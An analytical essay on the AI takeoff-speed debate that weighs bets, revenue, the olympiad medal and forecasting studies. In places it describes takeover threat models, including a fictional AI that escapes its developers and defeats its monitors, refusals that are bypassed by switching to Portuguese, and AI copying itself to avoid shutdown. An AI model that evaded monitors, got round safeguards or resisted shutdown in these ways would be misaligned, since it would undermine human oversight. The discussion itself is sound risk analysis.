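Ryan Greenblatt objected that AI progress has not slowed down. The length of the tasks AI can complete kept growing smoothly, and if anything faster, after developers stopped rapidly scaling up imitation. Ruthenis replied that Greenblatt was comparing progress inside one training run with progress from one model to the next. FOOM assumes a method that goes from random numbers through human level to superintelligence in a single run, without stopping for people to improve the method. A third participant suggested that the two agreed about the curves and differed only about the period they were looking at, which seems right. A training run that looks like an explosion when measured over months is one dot on a fairly smooth line in a plot of a decade of models.

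A related explanation is that language models may be making up for mediocre intelligence with huge amounts of knowledge, and that adding knowledge improves performance only slowly. As evidence, one commenter noted that a person improves much more over 1,000 games of chess or Go than an AI does. The reply was that hardly anyone has tried to make AI learn from few games, because it can easily play millions against itself. Game-playing networks are also perhaps 100 times smaller than language models, which are 10 to 100 times smaller than a human brain, and larger networks generally need fewer examples.

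If imitation or a reliance on knowledge explains the delay, a future AI that learns differently could still cross the human range in weeks. Ruthenis expects roughly the original picture to hold once someone builds real AGI. That position is consistent, but someone who thinks language models are the wrong kind of AI to test the picture can't also count the models' olympiad medal as evidence for it.

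If the best and worst human brains differ by a few tweaks, the computers that trained GPT-5 should already be enough for a superintelligence, given better algorithms that people could find without superhuman help. Forecasts that extend the trends in computing power suggest that it will take many more chips. The first prediction might be testable, but so far developers have both improved the algorithms and bought more chips, so the results don't show which prediction is right.

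### Has takeoff begun?

Scholl also asked Shlegeris whether anything in the previous eight years bore on the old debate about takeoff speed, which had mostly concerned AI much more advanced than any that existed. Scholl pointed out that neither the four-year nor the one-year doubling of world output in Christiano's test had happened, and that AI had no visible effect on output. He concluded that takeoff in this sense hadn't started, so people hadn't had much chance to learn whether it would be slow.

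World output is still growing at its usual rate in late 2026, so his argument holds for Christiano's test. It is weaker for the gradualist view as a whole, which also covers the period before takeoff. Years of steady growth in AI revenue and ability are some evidence about how that period is unfolding, even if the most important part is still ahead.

Another commenter thought takeoff had begun, but in a form nobody had pictured. People used to define takeoff as the time between AGI and superintelligence. Instead, they got AI that isn't AGI but has abilities most of them would once have taken as proof of it, and that was already making programmers and mathematicians more productive. The case of the Riemann hypothesis fits this view rather well. Takeoff seems to be well under way in mathematics but not in running a company.

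One respondent used this against the gradualists, arguing that Christiano had expected weaker AI to transform the world first, and it clearly hadn't. Anyone who thinks takeoff has begun, or expects superintelligence within a few years, should therefore call takeoff fast in Christiano's sense. The respondent held neither view and offered the argument as a conditional.

The conditional mostly holds, though Christiano's test is looser than it sounds, because the four years in which output doubles can include years of ordinary growth. Two years of 3% growth followed by two of 37% would double output, and so would three years of 3% followed by one of 83%. Superintelligence could therefore arrive soon and still follow a slow takeoff under the test. But growth would first have to jump from 3% to 37% or more, which hardly anyone would call gradual. A smooth takeoff can also fail the test if AI improves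 steadily but people are too slow to put it to use.

### Byrnes expects a different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, who had argued with Christiano about revenue in 2023, explained his own view more fully in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, whatever developers add to them. He expects a different kind of AI, based on a learning algorithm like the human brain's, to become superintelligent very suddenly. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

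Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers, and nobody knows how it works. Its design must be simple enough to fit in the genome. Yet with this one design, unmodified, humans have invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers haven't found, and that language models work without it by using enormous resources. As an example of what they lack, he says no AI could found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

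He puts numbers on how sudden the change would be:

- Training an AI with human-level ability would take about one consumer gaming chip, and 1,000 times less computation than developers were using for language models in 2022.
- Getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. The AI 2027 scenario has millions.
- In calendar time, this would take somewhere between no time at all and two years.

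Byrnes expects the last stretch to be so short because a brain-like AI wouldn't rely on imitation. Language models easily get human-level answers by copying people, then struggle to go further. A brain-like AI would have to figure everything out for itself, so most of the work would come before it could do anything useful. He compares it to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player and very little more to become far better than any human. If he is right, AI would cross the human range quickly, as Yudkowsky predicted, but it would be a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet.

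Byrnes doesn't need self-improvement to make this fast. He borrows a rough formula from Bostrom:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. People who expect a fast takeoff from language models think recalcitrance is high and rising, but that effort will rise even faster once AI does the research. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low for the new kind of AI, so ordinary effort will be enough for a fast takeoff. He believes Yudkowsky puts too much weight on AI doing AI research, because an AI that is good at research will already be good at everything else.

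A gradualist who shares Christiano's view would answer that progress stays smooth because developers can make up for an AI's other weaknesses, before it reaches human level, by making it faster or larger or by running more copies. Byrnes replies that some bottleneck would then have to let the AI become impressive but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. The gradualists in this exchange haven't named one either. But developers often discover what holds a technology back only after they have built it, so his failure to think of a bottleneck is fairly weak evidence that none exists.

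Gradualists also ask why nobody has found such a powerful idea already. Byrnes points to wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, which people could have invented years earlier. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved despite a $1 million prize and, for all anyone knew, might have an elegant proof. He doubted that billions of dollars of investment would necessarily have helped. The proof of November 2026 weakens this example a little, since it came after companies had spent enormous sums on AI that can do mathematics. The proof also makes it more plausible that today's AI will help find the missing algorithm. Byrnes allowed for this in principle, but he expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like a search engine or a programming library.

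His theory is hard to test with current evidence because he expects the new kind of AI to look obscure and useless until two years or less before superintelligence. Superintelligence would then appear in a world much like today's, with no economic boom beforehand. He did make one risky prediction, that language models won't reach superintelligence first, and he thought people would find out quite soon whether he was right. He expected the new kind of AI to arrive in 5 to 25 years. In a note added to the essay in July 2026, he said that the long series of efficiency gains in language models came from their dependence on data and computing power, and wouldn't carry over to brain-like AI.

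Doubting language models doesn't by itself lead to his conclusion. One critic also had no strong belief that these models would reach superintelligence, but still expected a takeoff lasting six months to a few years, with some chance that it would take about a decade. They disagree mainly about how much work will remain once the right method starts to show results.

### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

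The same question came up in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published their book. In *More Was Possible* (2025), the magazine editor Clara Collier argued that the book's conclusion depends on a fast takeoff, which it barely mentions. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that humanity gets only one real attempt at making a superintelligence safe. Collier replied that this is true only if earlier AIs are too different to learn from, and that people get more than one try if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She noted that AI had already spent plenty of time between the village idiot and Einstein, although Yudkowsky once predicted that it would spend almost none there. Yudkowsky had responded to a first version of the review by saying that his arguments didn't depend on a fast takeoff, but Collier disagreed.

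The alignment researcher Max Harms defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He quoted her first version, which called an intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows". Harms thought this was plainly wrong, because the speed of AI improvement doesn't affect the claims that superintelligence is possible, that AI minds are alien, that training can't reliably make them kind, and that almost any AI will want power. The book's fictional takeover features AIs that can't improve themselves very much, because Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to show that their argument works without an intelligence explosion.

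Harms also argued that continuous progress can be fast. The AI 2027 forecasters, for example, predicted an intelligence explosion by extending existing trends. On the claim that people get only one attempt, he compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have just noticed. Earlier space missions would help deflect it, but there would still be only one chance, because a miss would kill everyone. On this view, current AI safety work is relevant but may not be enough.

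Collier then corrected her wording. In her drafts, she had tried to distinguish FOOM, an intelligence explosion, fast takeoff and radical discontinuity, but she had ended up with the most extreme version, which she now agreed was inaccurate. She stood by a narrower claim, that the book's story makes sense only if there is a pretty radical discontinuity between the first AGI and the systems before it. She also thought gradual progress gave people a decent chance of a good outcome, though no guarantee, whereas the book was meant to prove that they had no chance.

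Much of what followed was about Sable, the AI in the book's story. Its developers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it works out how to escape. Collier read this as an AI gaining completely new abilities overnight. A defender answered that Sable had the same abilities as earlier models and was just better at using them, and that the story mentions earlier AIs with similar thoughts. Sable's engineers had combined three technical advances in one training run. The defender thought this was no stranger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which had combined outside tools, reinforcement learning and AI-generated training data. Collier admitted she was wrong to say that Sable invented a way of reasoning without words, because its engineers had built one in from the start. But another reader pointed out that Sable later develops a new way of thinking that makes it more capable and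 defeats its monitors, which is the kind of sudden jump she had meant.

Her best reply was a dilemma. If Sable is radically new, the book needs to explain why anyone should expect such a jump. If it is only somewhat better than its predecessors, the lessons from controlling them should help people control Sable. The defender answered that safeguards have often failed when models changed. For example, language models trained in English to refuse requests for drug recipes would still answer them in Portuguese. This is a good reason to expect more failures, but it doesn't show that every future safeguard will fail, as the book's argument requires.

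The philosopher Will MacAskill had made a similar complaint about discontinuity in his review. Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that critics kept misstating the book's view, which is that present safety work will be insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure of that, especially if later work had some extra time and help from near-human AI. He put the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40% and favoured trying many remedies at once. Bensinger had thought MacAskill was far more relaxed about the risk, and later accepted that he had been too confident in that reading.

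Harms is right that a gradual takeoff can still end badly. But Collier doubted that any single level of intelligence would let an AI take over the world. Biologists had told her that the biotechnology in takeover stories would need many slow experiments, however clever the AI was. She expected a wide range of capability in which AI is better than human experts but can't take over alone, and the outcome depends on how people respond.

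Speed affects how many years that band spans. Another reviewer thought that an AI which became godlike within days would almost certainly win, while one that took a decade to get clearly past human experts probably wouldn't. The reviewer put the chance that some alarming event would significantly change AI policy in time at more than 50%, but would have put it at about 5% under MIRI's older picture of FOOM. By these estimates, a slower takeoff would still be dangerous, but most of the book's certainty depends on a sudden one.

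### How much AI speeds up AI research

A gradual takeoff could also become a fast one if AI takes over the work of improving AI. Evidence on this is scarce, and the best is METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR guessed that AI accounts for 80% of the 1.9-fold speed-up there, and the estimates that follow depend heavily on that guess. At 80%, AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so its contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Applying the same 80% to METR's 95% interval gives a range from 1.4 to 2.4, and applying it to the lower estimate that includes other companies' models gives 1.3.

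An effect of that size is more than Byrnes seemed to expect from ordinary research tools, but well short of what MacAskill expects from AI that can do all AI research by itself. His best guess is that such AI would make three to five years of progress at the 2025 rate in one year. He gives a 10% to 20% chance to a much larger explosion, and others expect ten or more years of progress in one year.

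A doubled rate of progress is little help in predicting what comes next, because that depends on how strongly further progress increases the rate. Let p be the progress made from now on, measured in years at the old rate, and suppose that AI is currently improving at twice that rate. The invented figures below show three ways progress could continue.

| How the speed changes | Equation | p after 1 year | p after 2 years | p after 3 years |
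|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at twice the old rate | dp/dt = 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| It rises by 0.5 with each further unit of p | dp/dt = 2 + p/2 | 2.6 | 6.9 | 13.9 |
| It doubles with every 4 units of p | dp/dt = 2 × 2^(p/4) | 2.5 | 6.8 | No limit |

In the last case, progress becomes infinite after about 2.9 years. In reality, something would stop it first, such as a shortage of chips or good ideas. But at the two-year mark that path is almost identical to the one above it, and anyone measuring AI progress would have trouble telling the two apart. So even very good measurements may not settle the argument until shortly before the difference matters.

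If Christiano's original view is right, world economic growth should rise well above 3% before AI can improve itself without people, while on Yudkowsky's view it might not. Byrnes expects the decisive advance to come from researchers who now publish small experiments that few people read.

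## Why informed observers reached opposite verdicts

The people who scored the takeoff debate mostly agree about what happened. None of them denies that AI won an olympiad gold medal in 2025, that AI revenue has grown enormously, or that the world economy is still growing at its usual rate. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about arguments over AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts such disagreements by whether they concern definitional, factual, causal or moral premises. By that classification, very little of the takeoff dispute is factual and hardly any is moral. People mostly disagree about what counts as a takeoff and how much the agreed facts should change anyone's view.

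### One entry can reverse a verdict

Suppose Anna and Ben both start at even odds between a gradual and a sudden takeoff and begin from Christiano's estimates. AI revenue of $100 billion a year favours a gradual takeoff by 3 to 1, and the olympiad gold medal favours a sudden one by 7 to 3.

Anna accepts both figures, so her odds become 1 × 3 × 3/7 = 9/7, which is 56% for a gradual takeoff. Ben accepts the medal figure, but he agrees with Byrnes that believing in a fast takeoff implies nothing about how much money language models will make. He therefore sets the revenue ratio to 1, and his odds become 3/7, or 30%. They would publish opposite verdicts, Anna for the gradualists and Ben for their opponents, although they disagree only about the revenue ratio.

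Less drastic choices about revenue give results in between.

| Treatment of revenue | Revenue ratio | Final odds for gradual takeoff | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's original range, $10 million to $10 trillion | 3 | 9:7 | 56% |
| Top of the range raised to $100 trillion | 7/3 | 1:1 | 50% |
| Bottom also raised to $1 billion | 5/3 | 5:7 | 42% |
| Byrnes's reply accepted | 1 | 3:7 | 30% |

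Christiano was himself willing to raise the top of the range, and with that change the revenue and the medal cancel exactly.

Ben's position also depends on why he ignores revenue. If his reason is that language models aren't an early form of AGI, he should probably ignore the medal too, because language models won it, and that would leave him at 50%. He can still count the medal as evidence if he relies on Christiano's argument that an early gold shows how far engineering effort can improve a neglected ability, since that argument might hold for any kind of AI.

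Multiplying these two ratios is not strictly valid. The revenue calculation counts a takeoff as fast if growth explodes before general AI earns about $10 trillion a year, but *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* does not define "hard takeoff" that way. Christiano's reasoning there was about engineering effort and smooth scaling. Multiplying also assumes that the two observations are independent under each view, but the same improvements in language models helped produce both. The percentages show how sensitive a verdict is to one judgment, but they are not useful as estimates.

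### Different questions under one name

Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that a rapid takeoff is under way, while the LessWrong contributor who compared "AGI Ruin" with Christiano's reply in spring 2026 saw only steady improvement. Both can be right, because Gietelink Oldenziel was judging how soon and how quickly AI would advance, and the other contributor was judging whether it had advanced in jumps.

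The word "gradualist" causes similar confusion. In late 2021 Yudkowsky said that events such as AlphaGo had surprised gradualists, and gave Hanson as his example. Christiano took this as a claim that his own model kept failing, and asked for a bet. But *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that Hanson thought AI would start out as uploaded human brains. Christiano's case never depended on that, so a verdict on Hanson is weak evidence about Christiano.

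Observers could reach opposite verdicts on a single claim because it could be read in several ways. The 2023 scorecard credited Hanson with expecting progress to come from many small improvements. A reader objected that the first system to reach a new level is usually full of clumsy fixes, which developers later strip out. The reader expected someone to match GPT-4 within two or three years with very simple code and at most two new ideas. The author replied that the verdict depended on what the original disagreement meant. Hanson seemed to win if it was about whether many people in many places would contribute, and Yudkowsky if it was about whether the finished design would be elegant, though the author wasn't happy with that word. The author couldn't say who was right about whether progress would be "incremental" without a definition of the term.

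The date and the shape of takeoff are separate questions, but an answer to one can make an answer to the other less plausible. In a comment on the debate, Kokotajlo reasoned that if human-level AI arrives in 2030, then on Christiano's view the world economy should double between 2025 and 2028 and again in 2029, and growth should already be picking up. He saw no sign of that. Anyone who agrees has to doubt either the early date or the slow takeoff. Kokotajlo said that Christiano and Ajeya Cotra had mostly given up the early date, while he had mostly given up the slow takeoff.

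This seems to me the clearest case of the same evidence pushing careful people in different directions.

AI has since advanced faster than most people expected, while world output has hardly changed, so the early date is now harder to give up.

### Which systems count as early AGI

Christiano and Byrnes looked at the same revenue and disagreed about whether it was evidence about takeoff. Christiano treats language models as weak versions of the AI that will eventually transform the world, in which case every year of revenue and test scores since GPT-3 would count as evidence. Byrnes thinks the precursors of that AI don't exist yet, and if he is right, there is almost no evidence so far.

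Others on Byrnes's side of the debate expect sudden progress to begin at a different point. One LessWrong contributor wrote that people had only ever expected it once AI was good enough to do AI research and improve itself. That is a fair reading of the 2008 debate, in which self-improvement was Yudkowsky's main argument. The contributor was willing to bet, at about 2 to 1, that the central predictions of "Takeoff Speeds" would fail, but admitted to finding the smoothness so far mildly surprising. That surprise implies the contributor had given smooth progress a lower probability than a gradualist would, so the likelihood ratio in favor of gradualism should be a little above 1 even on the contributor's own account.

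A stricter critic objected to calling rising benchmark scores "intelligence". The critic wanted a reason to think that whatever produces the scores resembles whatever lets humans reshape the world. Without such a reason, an AI could pass every test on the list and observers would still learn nothing about takeoff.

The boundary between language models and "real" AGI may also be less sharp than Byrnes's argument requires. One commenter, who agreed with him about almost everything else, suggested that a language model might extract useful algorithms from the neuroscience literature and help people test them in new designs. Language models would then be precursors of the new AI in a practical sense, even if the two worked quite differently. How much they had sped up its arrival would matter for Christiano's view, whatever they were called.

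### Whether a view without numbers can lose

In 2021 Yudkowsky judged that he had fared better than Hanson. In 2025 a commenter who reread part of Yudkowsky's exchange with Christiano thought Christiano looked slightly better, but found it hard to tell because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions. The scorer's rules determine whether a record with few confident predictions can count against someone.

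Christiano had tried to get around the problem by listing subjects on which he expected to forecast better than Yudkowsky, including how often measurable trends break, which areas AI profits would come from, how much spending on AI would grow, and how far DeepMind was ahead of its rivals. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano write down his view of the next five years and take credit if it came true. Christiano answered that if they turned out to agree about the near future, Yudkowsky shouldn't claim five years later that the world had looked the way he said. He also thought it would be an important asymmetry if his own view of AGI had a bearing on near-term questions and Yudkowsky's had none.

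Christiano sometimes claimed more than this allows. He once wrote that Yudkowsky had made few precise predictions, so it was unclear whether anyone could evaluate his track record, but that the predictions would look bad if he had made them. That may well be true, but nobody can score predictions that Yudkowsky didn't make.

Byrnes used his tritium analogy to distinguish theories from the people who hold them. The theory that takeoff will be fast may imply nothing about revenue in 2026, but each believer had some expectation about it and may have been wrong. Christiano's complaint is therefore fair as a criticism of people's judgment, and Byrnes's reply is a reasonable defence of the theory.

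If near-term events can't count against a theory, they can't count in its favor either. Yudkowsky's side can't dismiss years of smooth progress as irrelevant and still cite AlphaGo as support, unless it explains why only AlphaGo bears on the theory.

### Measures and baselines

Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI had progressed more slowly than they predicted, while Todd found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. These findings are compatible because progress was slower than in one very fast scenario but faster than most other people had forecast.

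Observers also reached opposite verdicts on the olympiad medal. Epoch AI compared it with what AI could do a few months earlier and thought people had learned little from it, because AI could already solve problems of that difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute compared it with forecasts made three years earlier, in its 2022 tournament, and listed it among the tournament's biggest surprises.

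People also choose different things to measure. Yudkowsky said that he cared about AI suddenly becoming usable in new areas, that Christiano cared about sudden changes in profit, and that each shrugged at the other's concern. For example, Yudkowsky thought the number of people using machine translation might jump, but doubted that any company could charge much for it. Christiano expected its value to grow gradually, and thought that counts of users or translated words depended too much on definitions. If use jumped while revenue grew slowly, both men could say that events had gone as they expected.

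Scorers seldom acknowledge how much their choice of method affects their verdicts. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 essay series about the near future of AI, is an exception. It acknowledges that one choice of method substantially affected the grade for the only prediction it marked wrong.

### One settled bet and many vague predictions

Yudkowsky pointed out in 2025 that his peers had once clearly bet against him and that he had won. The commenter who favoured Christiano knew about the bet but still judged that Christiano's broader predictions had done better, which meant weighing one clear result against several vague ones.

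The clear result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of 2, or one bit. If each vague prediction favours Christiano by a factor of only 1.2 (an invented figure), three independent predictions give a combined factor of about 1.7, which is too little to outweigh the bet, but four give about 2.1, which is enough. The verdict can therefore depend on whether revenue, investment and smoother progress in coding count as three separate successes or one. They are probably closer to one, since they all followed from companies scaling up language models.

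The bet is also not a random sample of what the two men disagreed about. Christiano reports that they also looked for claims Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too could make some surprising predictions. They found no clean disagreement that would resolve before the end of the world, so the formal record consists of one question.

The 2022 tournament shows how much the choice of questions can matter even when every question is clear. Its organizers asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions, of which 38 had known answers by 2025. On four questions about AI progress, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. On clean energy, both groups were too optimistic, but the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters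 expected $4.50 and the real figure was $7.50. Someone who counted only the AI questions would have judged the experts clearly more accurate, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

There seems to be no neutral way to handle the vague predictions. Discarding them would make scoring easier, but it would leave only one bet, which Christiano had described beforehand as mostly a test of one intuition. Keeping them would require the scorer to decide what they meant.

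### Which verdicts still conflict

Many of the disagreements disappear once each verdict comes with its criterion.

| Pair of verdicts | What each was judging | Still in conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Gietelink Oldenziel: a rapid takeoff is under way. Scholl: takeoff hasn't started. | The pace of AI progress; the growth of world output | No |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo: slower than predicted. Todd: faster than predicted. | One fast scenario; forecasts by many groups | No |
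| Epoch AI: people learned little from the medal. Forecasting Research Institute: the medal was a big surprise. | AI ability a few months earlier; forecasts from 2022 | No |
| Reviewers: Christiano is ahead. Christiano: a slow takeoff has a 40% chance. | The path so far; the doubling test | No |
| Yudkowsky: he did better than Hanson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*: Hanson did a little better. | The same debate | Yes |
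| Christiano: revenue favours a gradual takeoff. Byrnes: revenue this small should move nobody. | The same revenue | Yes |
| A 2026 contributor: steady progress favours Christiano. A reader: steady progress says little about the next step. | The same progress | Yes |

Future events could help settle some of the remaining disputes more than others. They won't do much to settle the dispute over Hanson, because it is about what he meant in 2008 by words such as "content". They could settle the dispute over revenue. If language models become superintelligent, Byrnes is wrong about which systems matter, and if their usefulness levels off well short of that, Christiano loses much of his case. The dispute over steady progress is harder to settle, because a threshold at which AI becomes dangerous might not be visible until AI has crossed it.

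### Loyalty and selective reading

People on both sides conceded quite a lot, which suggests they weren't just scoring their own side as the winner. Yudkowsky admitted that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to cross the human range. Christiano wrote down in advance how much losing the olympiad bet would change his view, and then accepted that he had lost. Collier withdrew her strongest claim about Yudkowsky's book. The contributor who preferred Christiano's predictions in 2026 still agreed with most of "AGI Ruin", so loyalty would have led them to favor Yudkowsky's.

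Loyalty may have affected how strictly people judged. One critic had objected to Yudkowsky claiming a good track record without scored forecasts, writing "Log score or it didn't happen". The critic then shared an essay that called Yudkowsky's track record bad on the basis of equally unscored predictions. When a defender of Yudkowsky complained of a double standard, the critic replied that it is reasonable to point out apparent mistakes even when nobody can score them. Pointing out apparent successes is equally reasonable, so the complaint seems justified.

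Both leading debaters also emphasised the evidence that suited them. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo and the bet, and Christiano cited revenue. Loyalty would explain this, but so would each man having sincerely built his view around the things he thought mattered. It is hard to tell from the record which explanation is right.

Selective reading and faulty memory account for part of the conflict over Hanson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* draws on a skim of some of the debate and reports that the "recollected mythology" of it differed somewhat from what the two men had written. Yudkowsky's missing "Car Design Cortex" argument is one example.

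Poor reading can't explain the dispute between Christiano and Byrnes, who discussed one revenue figure at length, conceded points to each other, and still disagreed about what it meant. Experiments on a related question suggest that this kind of disagreement is normal.

### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* is the most careful attempt to explain why informed people still disagree about AI. It describes a project in which people who disagreed about the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe before 2100 worked together to find out why. Such a catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation doesn't recover. The project didn't address takeoff speed directly, but many of the same arguments came up.

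The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The researchers found the concerned participants, all domain experts, through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

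| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median risk by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median risk by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The groups' estimates hardly converged, and not all of the change came from the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

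Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. The groups also agreed that AI would very probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans about 400 years earlier than the sceptics did, so the disagreement was partly about takeoff.

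### Why evidence from the next few years did so little

The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and concentrated on those that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

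A small figure is less surprising than it may seem. People's expected future belief should equal their present belief, because anyone who expects new evidence to persuade them should already have changed their mind. In the researchers' example, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25%. A question has a 20% chance of resolving "yes", which might lower this estimate to 6.2%, while "no" would raise it to 29.7%. The expected estimate is still 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7). A question can therefore matter a great deal to someone and still change their estimate only slightly in the most likely case. The researchers add that if people could expect a single question to close most of a large gap, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

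The questions people usually argue about, such as near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, didn't seem to be strong cruxes for either group. Most takeoff scorecards rely on similar evidence, so they were unlikely to produce agreement. The concerned group's strongest cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI visibly seeking power.

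Observers' starting beliefs also matter. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people who start with the same beliefs, and who know each other's conclusions and rationality, can't disagree. The paper notes that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is doubtful in practice, and it fails here. At the end of the collaboration, the median concerned participant's odds of catastrophe were about 208 times the median sceptic's.

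Such a gap can widen even when both groups fully agree about new evidence. If both accepted an observation that tripled the odds of catastrophe, the sceptics' estimate would rise from 0.12% to 0.36% and the concerned group's from 20% to 43%, widening the gap from about 20 percentage points to more than 42.

The starting points came partly from views that had little to do with AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals that humans wiped out on most continents. One LessWrong commenter saw a similar difference between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano assumes markets are fairly efficient, so someone usually exploits a valuable improvement before it can produce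 a huge jump. Yudkowsky thinks markets often leave large gains untouched, and wrote a book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, about why. A few years of AI revenue won't change either belief much.

### Confirmation-seeking or different expectations?

Twenty-two people is a small sample, and the institute chose them because they disagreed. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics argued that the result was still informative, because the sceptics could quite possibly have raised their estimates by a few points after looking more closely, and they did not.

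The larger 2022 tournament had a similar result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side's views changed much after four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments. They think this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking to confirm their views on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They note in support that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. Those people also overestimated how worried others were.

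The contrast between near and distant forecasts is weak evidence of bias. Someone who sincerely holds Yudkowsky's view expects fairly normal years followed by a disaster, so their forecasts would show the same contrast even if they weren't looking for confirmation. Misjudging other people's forecasts is harder to explain this way, and suggests that some participants spent too much time among people who agreed with them. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their views. The researchers thought this was more likely to reflect trust in those peers' reasoning than a wish to fit in, though they couldn't separate the two.

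This also happens outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents in this way. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but many better understood where it applied.

Forecasting records have not so far shown which side is right. The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views on long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. The tournament's next large group of questions will resolve in 2030.
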